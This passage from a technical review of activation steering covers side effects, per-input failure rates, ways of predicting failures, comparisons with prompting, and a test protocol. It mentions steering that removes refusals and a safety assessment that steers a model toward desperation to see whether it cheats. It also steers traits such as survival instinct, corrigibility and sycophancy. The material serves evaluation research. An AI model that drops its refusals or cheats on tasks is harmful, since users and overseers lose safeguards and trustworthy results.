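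The largest possible difference on this scale is 4, so the steering was very strong. A judge reading extremely hostile or anxious text might also lower its scores for several traits at once. Feng and colleagues found a milder effect with persona vectors: steering toward "nervous" changed the correlated trait "careless" only 18% as much as it changed "nervous". But *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors* (2026) reports that vectors for five supposedly distinct traits mostly changed one general quality, agency, even when the vectors were orthogonal.

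*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) has the most thorough attribute-change matrix for language models. Ong, Sim and colleagues measured 67 behaviors in three models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. For each steering vector, they generated answers to 96 prompts at five strengths and fitted a line to each behavior's score across those strengths. Steering one behavior significantly changed, on average, 33% to 50% of the others, or about 22 to 33 behaviors. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with about 0.007 for random directions.

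Many effects were not symmetric. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had effects with opposite signs. In one model, steering toward thoroughness increased disclosure of uncertainty, but steering toward disclosing uncertainty reduced thoroughness. Cosine similarity can't predict this asymmetry because it is the same in both directions. It explained at most 19% of the variation in side effects, and the best of five alternatives, some of which adjusted for covariance, explained at most 23%. Low similarity to a model's refusal direction was no evidence that a vector would leave refusals unchanged.

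Ong and colleagues predicted side effects more successfully when they treated writing to a representation and reading from it separately. They trained probes on ordinary text and estimated how a steering vector changes between the steered layer and the layer the probes read. Among the 10% of side effects they predicted to be largest, they got the direction right 68% to 78% of the time, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common direction. The size of a side effect depended mostly on the affected behavior, so some behaviors seem to be easily changed by accident, like the scale in Pati and Lerch's melodies.

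Side effects can matter for safety. Siu, Crispino and colleagues (2025), in *SteeringSafety*, tested five steering methods on three models, using 18 datasets. They measured entanglement as

√[(1/N) Σ (y′ − y)²]

where y and y′ are the scores before and after steering on each of the N untargeted datasets. Scores for social behaviors, such as avoiding sycophancy, fell by up to 76%. Removing refusals lowered scores for commonsense morality by up to 26%. Steering against hallucination shifted political answers by up to 25% to the right or 28% to the left, depending on the model. These are the extremes of many combinations and not typical results, but they occurred on topics that a developer working on hallucination might never think to check.

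### Compensating for side effects

A therapy chatbot should be warm without being sycophantic. Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, tried to make Llama 2 7B Chat behave this way. Without steering, the model scored 85.0 for sycophancy and 61.5 for warmth. Steering against sycophancy lowered these scores to 46.0 and 26.5, and adding a warmth vector raised warmth only to 30.0.

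Ogasawara and colleagues' alternative method describes each activation by one coordinate per trait and sets those coordinates to chosen values, instead of adding the same amount to every activation. With this method, sycophancy was 51.5 and warmth was 43.0, still 18.5 points below its unsteered level, although the aim was to raise it. They found few training examples that were warm but not sycophantic, so the vectors contained little information about the target combination.

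They also measured how much one trait's score varied as they steered another. For pairs with highly similar vectors, this sensitivity fell from 1.508 to 0.827 on average. But the sensitivity of wealth-seeking to steering myopia fell by a larger proportion, from 0.571 to 0.223, although those two vectors were already almost at right angles. Most of the benefit therefore probably comes from setting the coordinates to fixed values, not from orthogonalization. The clear benefit of orthogonalization is that the order in which one steers the traits no longer matters.

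A simpler approach is to choose compensating strengths from measured side effects. Suppose a pitch vector raises pitch by 10 semitones and shortens notes by 3 ticks, while a duration vector lengthens notes by 8 ticks and lowers pitch by 2 semitones. To lengthen notes by 8 ticks without changing the pitch, solve

10α_p − 2α_d = 0

−3α_p + 8α_d = 8

The solution is α_p ≈ 0.22 and α_d ≈ 1.08. This calculation assumes that effects are proportional to strength and add up when the vectors are combined, but it needs no assumption about angles. Ong and colleagues found only minor departures from proportionality over the strengths they used, though they steered one behavior at a time.

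Their results also suggest that this approach may be able to hold a few behaviors constant, but that holding dozens constant would probably require steering strengths large enough to damage the text. A single pattern, from elaborate to terse answers, accounted for about 64% of the variation in the side effects, and each matrix had fewer than five effective dimensions.

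## Judging whether steering works from one input to the next

Most steering results are averages over many inputs, which can hide failures. Suppose one vector raises a score by 1 on every prompt, while another raises it by 2 on two thirds of the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest. Both have an average effect of 1. Someone who picks the best of several outputs can mostly ignore the difference, but it matters a lot when every output has to be reliable.

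### Why music is easier to judge

A program can measure pitch and note density, so a researcher can decode melodies with and without an attribute vector and count how many become busier. Prokopiou and colleagues similarly counted the continuations that moved in the intended direction.

Most music studies give only averages. Roberts and colleagues averaged the effect of each vector over 256 codes. *Flat Latent Manifolds for Human-machine Co-creation of Music* reports correlations between steering strength and attribute over 5,000 samples. These correlations mix the vector's effect with differences between the starting melodies. The paper also excludes any sample whose altered code went outside the usual range of a coordinate. Neither study shows how many melodies became sparser when the vector should have made them busier.

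Such a failure does a musician little harm. The same paper describes a live session in which a professional drummer and the model took turns for about ten minutes. The drummer played two bars, and the model encoded them, drew a random point near the code and decoded it as a reply. The aim was to give the drummer ideas, so an unexpected reply could be a good one. According to the paper, it makes no sense to measure the quality of art objectively, and human ratings of interpolations are heavily biased.

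Honesty and caution are harder to measure, and mistakes have worse consequences. No program can compute honesty from a text, so researchers rely on multiple-choice questions or on another model as a judge, and the judge's errors can make steering look better than it is. Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, point out that strong steering often produces broken text, which a judge may score as hallucination when they are steering toward hallucination. They therefore accepted a setting only if more than 28 of 32 answers were at least partly fluent.

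Suppose a steering vector works on 90% of inputs and its failures are independent. A musician who tries it on three melodies has a 99.9% chance of getting at least one usable result, and can delete the rest. If a company uses such a vector to stop a chatbot from giving dangerous advice, it will fail in about 100 of every 1,000 risky conversations, and nobody will check the answers before users read them. How reliable a vector needs to be depends more on who checks the output than on the medium. A novelist who steers the tone of a draft can discard the failures too, but when a video game generates its soundtrack as the player moves, nobody can remove the bad passages before the player hears them.

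### Inputs that move the wrong way

In the tests of 36 behaviors in Llama 2 7B Chat, Braun also counted how often steering failed on individual inputs. For each behavior, Braun computed a vector from 250 multiple-choice questions and tested it on 500 others. The score for a question was

m = logit(answer that shows the behavior) − logit(other answer)

where a logit is the model's raw score for a token. Steering moved a question the wrong way if it lowered m.

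Steering raised m on average but lowered it on about a third of the questions. That share ranged from 3% to 50% across behaviors. It was around half for the six least steerable behaviors, as one would expect from a vector with no consistent effect.

Steering can move m in the right or wrong direction without changing the model's answer. If steering raises m from −3 to −2, the model still assigns the other answer a probability of 88%. A developer needs to know both how many inputs had m move the wrong way and how many answers changed.

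*Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) attributes part of the variation across inputs to spurious biases that have little to do with the behavior, such as a model's preference for answer tokens like "A" or "Yes". *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs* adds that many behaviors could not be steered at any layer, with any of the strengths tried.

Braun found two properties of the training examples that predict which behaviors steer reliably. One is how well the examples agree on a direction. Each question gives a difference Δᵢ between the activations for its two answers, and the steering vector s is the average of these differences. The average projection of the differences onto s equals the length of s, so if all the differences have the same length L, then

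average cosine similarity between Δᵢ and s = ‖s‖ / L

For the most steerable behaviors, the differences were about twice as long as the vector, which implies an average similarity of roughly 0.5, or an angle of 60°. For the least steerable, they were more than four times as long, which implies a similarity below 0.25. An angle of 60° is substantial agreement in a space of 4,096 dimensions, where unrelated directions are nearly at right angles, but the vector is still only a rough approximation of the difference for any single question.

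The other predictor is the one mentioned earlier, how well the two groups separate along the steering vector. To measure it with the discriminability index, d′, Braun projected every activation onto the line through the two group averages and set the averages at −1 and 1. Then

d′ = (mean₊ − mean₋) / √(½(var₊ + var₋)) = 2 / σ

where σ is the typical spread within a group. With σ = 0.65, d′ is about 3.1, and if the groups are bell-shaped, about 6% of the examples fall on the wrong side of the midpoint. With σ = 1, d′ is 2 and the share rises to 16%.

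### The limits of one added vector

Adding αs moves every activation by the same distance in the same direction. Braun found that the relative variation in the lengths of the differences was similar for reliable and unreliable behaviors, so using one strength for every question doesn't seem to explain the unreliability. The differences for the unreliable behaviors pointed in less consistent directions, and changing the strength can't correct a wrong direction.

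Braun also tried to improve the vectors by adding instructions, worked examples or both to the training prompts. None of the seven prompt versions was consistently best, and steering shifted answers the wrong way on 29% to 43% of questions, depending on the version. Vectors for the same behavior could differ greatly between versions, with cosine similarities from 0.07 to 0.86, yet a behavior that was hard to steer with one version was usually hard to steer with the others. Braun concludes that the problem lies in how the model represents the behavior, and that unreliable behaviors need a more flexible method than adding a constant vector.

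However, success on a question with one version of the vector was often a poor guide to success with another, and results from some versions were even negatively correlated. One vector may therefore work on a question where another fails, so it might help to choose among several vectors for each input before trying nonlinear methods. Braun also used layer 13 and a strength of 1 for all 36 behaviors, so choosing settings for each behavior might eliminate some of the failures.

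### Predicting failures

The logit lens, which reads the answer directly from a layer's activation, can also suggest why steering will fail. Billa compares it with a small trained network that first corrects the activation, which gives three cases:

- Neither finds the answer. The model doesn't represent the concept at that layer, and no steering method should work.
- Only the trained network finds it. The information is present, but in a form that the model's last step can't read. Adding a difference in means should fail, though a nonlinear method might work.
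- The logit lens finds it. Adding the vector should work.

Billa steered Gemma-2-2B from London toward Paris. At layer 13, the middle of the network, the logit lens found nothing and steering left the text unchanged. Steering at layer 22 made the model continue "Big Ben is located in" with "the heart of Paris, France". As a rule of thumb, Billa recommends giving up on a concept if the logit lens is less than 5% accurate at every layer and going ahead if it exceeds 10% at any layer. One exception is odd and even numbers, for which the logit lens was 27% accurate but steering had almost no effect, because the vector pointed toward thousands of other tokens more strongly than toward "odd".

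These predictions concern concepts and layers. To study individual failures, Billa took the prompts where the model's top answer was not the target, computed five measurements for each, and used a clustering algorithm to group similar prompts. Each share is given as a range across three kinds of question.

| Type of failure | Share of failures | Sign | Billa's explanation or advice |
|---|---|---|---|
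| Wrong direction | 30–90% | The activation has a negative projection onto the steering vector | The model doesn't encode the concept for this prompt |
| Indistinguishable from success | 10–35% | All measurements match those of correct prompts | The correct answer ranks second to fifth, so examine the full probabilities |
| Chaotic regime | 10–27% | Small random changes have large effects | Try a neighboring layer |
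| Low engagement | About 10% | Random changes have little effect, and the projection is small | The model doesn't process the prompt |

The table is more useful as a list of things to check than as an estimate of how common each failure is. A share of 30% to 90% is very imprecise, and the algorithm divides any data into groups, whether or not real types exist. The groups were only moderately distinct, with scores of 0.32 to 0.59 on a scale where 1 means perfect separation. Billa also seems to count questions the model couldn't answer even without steering, while Braun counts inputs that steering made worse.

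Hundia and colleagues tested whether the line used for d′ can identify individual failures. They steered the model, ran its answer through the unsteered model, and checked which side of the midpoint the activation fell on. They then measured how well this matched the actual behavior, using a correlation that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance. On multiple-choice questions, the correlation was 0.92 to 1.00 for short-sighted choices, corrigibility and hallucination, whose d′ reached roughly 5 to 10. It was between −0.07 and 0.30 for survival instinct and sycophancy, whose d′ was 1.7 to 2.5.

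Overlap between the groups probably doesn't explain all of the second result, since a d′ of 2 should still put most examples on the correct side. The steered answers may also differ from the training examples in some other way. When the model wrote whole answers instead of a letter, the check was unreliable even for high-d′ behaviors. This is a serious limitation because whole answers, unlike letters, are hard to judge without the check.

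The check also comes after the model has answered. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) uses the model's internal state to predict, before the model finishes writing, whether a steering attempt will succeed. This could let developers use steering only where it is likely to work.

### Comparisons with prompting and across models

Even a reliable vector isn't much use if asking the model for the concept in a prompt works better. Prompting did best in the original comparison on *AxBench*, which scores the concept, the instruction and fluency from 0 to 2 each.

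Later work changed some of the ranking. *Steering LLMs?* reports that sparse autoencoders come close to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that takes relatively little compute, if researchers use labeled examples to choose the features. *MetaSteer* (Jafari, Xue and Salim, 2026) reports a method that beat prompting on all six models tested. The combined score rose from 1.32 to 1.55 in Llama 3.1 8B, and from 1.53 to 1.59 in Qwen3-4B, where the gain was smallest.

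But MetaSteer trains small changes to the model's attention layers instead of adding a vector. It trains them on pairs of better and worse answers and uses the same changes for every concept. The concept seems to enter through the model's input, so the method is arguably closer to training a model to follow requests for a concept than to steering. Its success therefore doesn't show that adding a difference in means can work better than prompting.

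The combined scores also reveal little about individual answers. The ones Jafari and colleagues report match the harmonic mean of the three average scores. If half the answers express the concept perfectly but ignore the instruction, the other half do the reverse, and all are fluent, the averages are 1, 1 and 2. Their harmonic mean is 1.2, even though every answer fails on one measure and would score 0 on its own. To measure reliability, researchers should combine the scores for each answer before averaging.

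A method that works on one model may also fail on another. *Steering off Course* (Da Silva, Sethuraman and colleagues, 2025) tested three methods on up to 36 models from 14 families, with 1.5 to 70 billion parameters. DoLa adjusts the next-token probabilities by contrasting late layers with early ones. Function vectors and task vectors carry information from worked examples of a task into a prompt without examples. The original studies had tested these methods on only a few models. In the larger test, many models showed no improvement, and some got worse.

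The failure rates don't carry over directly to the plain difference in means, because they were measured on other methods. The warning about small samples of models does carry over, and it also applies to most of the music results, since many of them come from a single network.

### Where steering is useful anyway

Steering needs no retraining, and a developer can compute a vector in minutes and remove it at any time. It therefore doesn't have to work for every behavior to be useful, as long as someone finds out which ones it works for. Hundia and colleagues show how much its effect can vary between behaviors. They used d′ to pick three layers per behavior, then chose the best layer and strength on separate questions. The table gives the share of multiple-choice answers that showed the behavior, before and after steering.

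| Behavior | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted choices | 24% → 98% | 68% → 92% | 34% → 90% |
| Corrigibility | 44% → 84% | 86% → 100% | 32% → 84% |
| Hallucination | 32% → 76% | 36% → 66% | 28% → 66% |
| Survival instinct | 68% → 80% | 46% → 78% | 48% → 80% |
| Sycophancy | 54% → 78% | 86% → 82% | 62% → 74% |

Many of these effects are large, and the search took few runs. Testing three layers at five strengths takes 15 runs, compared with 110 for all 22 layers, and typically achieved 97% of the best possible gain. In free text, vectors averaged over whole answers did about as well by this measure, but vectors from the last token were much less dependable.

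The table still shows only net changes. Each test had 50 questions, so Gemma's sycophantic answers rose from 27 to 39. Twelve answers could have changed as intended, or 15 could have while 3 changed the other way. This may not matter to someone who wants a model to be less short-sighted on average, but it matters to someone who wants to guarantee that a model never hallucinates a drug dose. No result here comes close to supporting such a guarantee.

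Steering can also help researchers study a model, which requires less reliability than controlling one. Billa reports that Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic found in 2026 that 171 emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a large commercial model, correspond to directions that affect its behavior. A laboratory assessing a model's safety could, for example, steer it toward desperation and see whether it begins to cheat.

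If the model cheats on even a few prompts in such a test, and random vectors of the same length don't have this effect, the assessors have found something worth investigating. If it doesn't cheat, it may be robust, or the vector may have failed on those prompts. To rule out the second explanation, the assessors would have to show that the vector reliably changes the model's state on similar inputs. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using interpretability for safety, and an assessment that skipped this check would run that risk.

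### A test protocol

The following steps work for language models and, with small changes, for music models:

1. Decide in advance how to score the attribute and what failure rate is acceptable. Use one set of inputs to compute the vector, another to choose the layer and strength, and a third for the final test. The third set should include the kinds of prompt that real users will write, because a vector that works on multiple-choice questions may not work on conversations. For MusicVAE, use melodies that played no part in computing the attribute vector.

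2. Run every test input with and without steering, and record the change for each one. Report the average, the share that moved the wrong way, the share of answers that changed in each direction, and the worst cases. If the model samples its output at random, compare two unsteered runs as well, since some inputs will seem to move by chance.

3. Use enough inputs for the failure rate that matters. If none of n inputs fails, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A perfect result on 50 questions is compatible with a failure rate of 6%. Ruling out a rate above 0.1% takes about 3,000 inputs without a single failure.

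4. Repeat the test with several random vectors of the same length, at the same layer and positions. A random vector should move roughly half the inputs the wrong way. If the steering vector's share isn't clearly lower, its average effect may come from a few inputs with large changes.

5. Ask for the attribute in a prompt, on the same inputs and with the same scoring. Test the prompt and the vector together too, since they may fail on different inputs. MusicVAE takes no written prompts, so the comparison there could be a simple edit to the notes, such as adding repeated notes to make a melody busier.

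6. Score the quality of each output along with the attribute, and count a success only if the same output passes both tests. For text, this means that the answer has to be fluent and address the question. A person should read some of the outputs with the highest attribute scores, because that is where a judge is most likely to have rewarded nonsense.

7. Measure behaviors that the vector isn't supposed to change, including refusals and accuracy on ordinary questions. Choose them before looking at the results, and count the individual answers that got worse, since gains on some questions can cancel losses on others.
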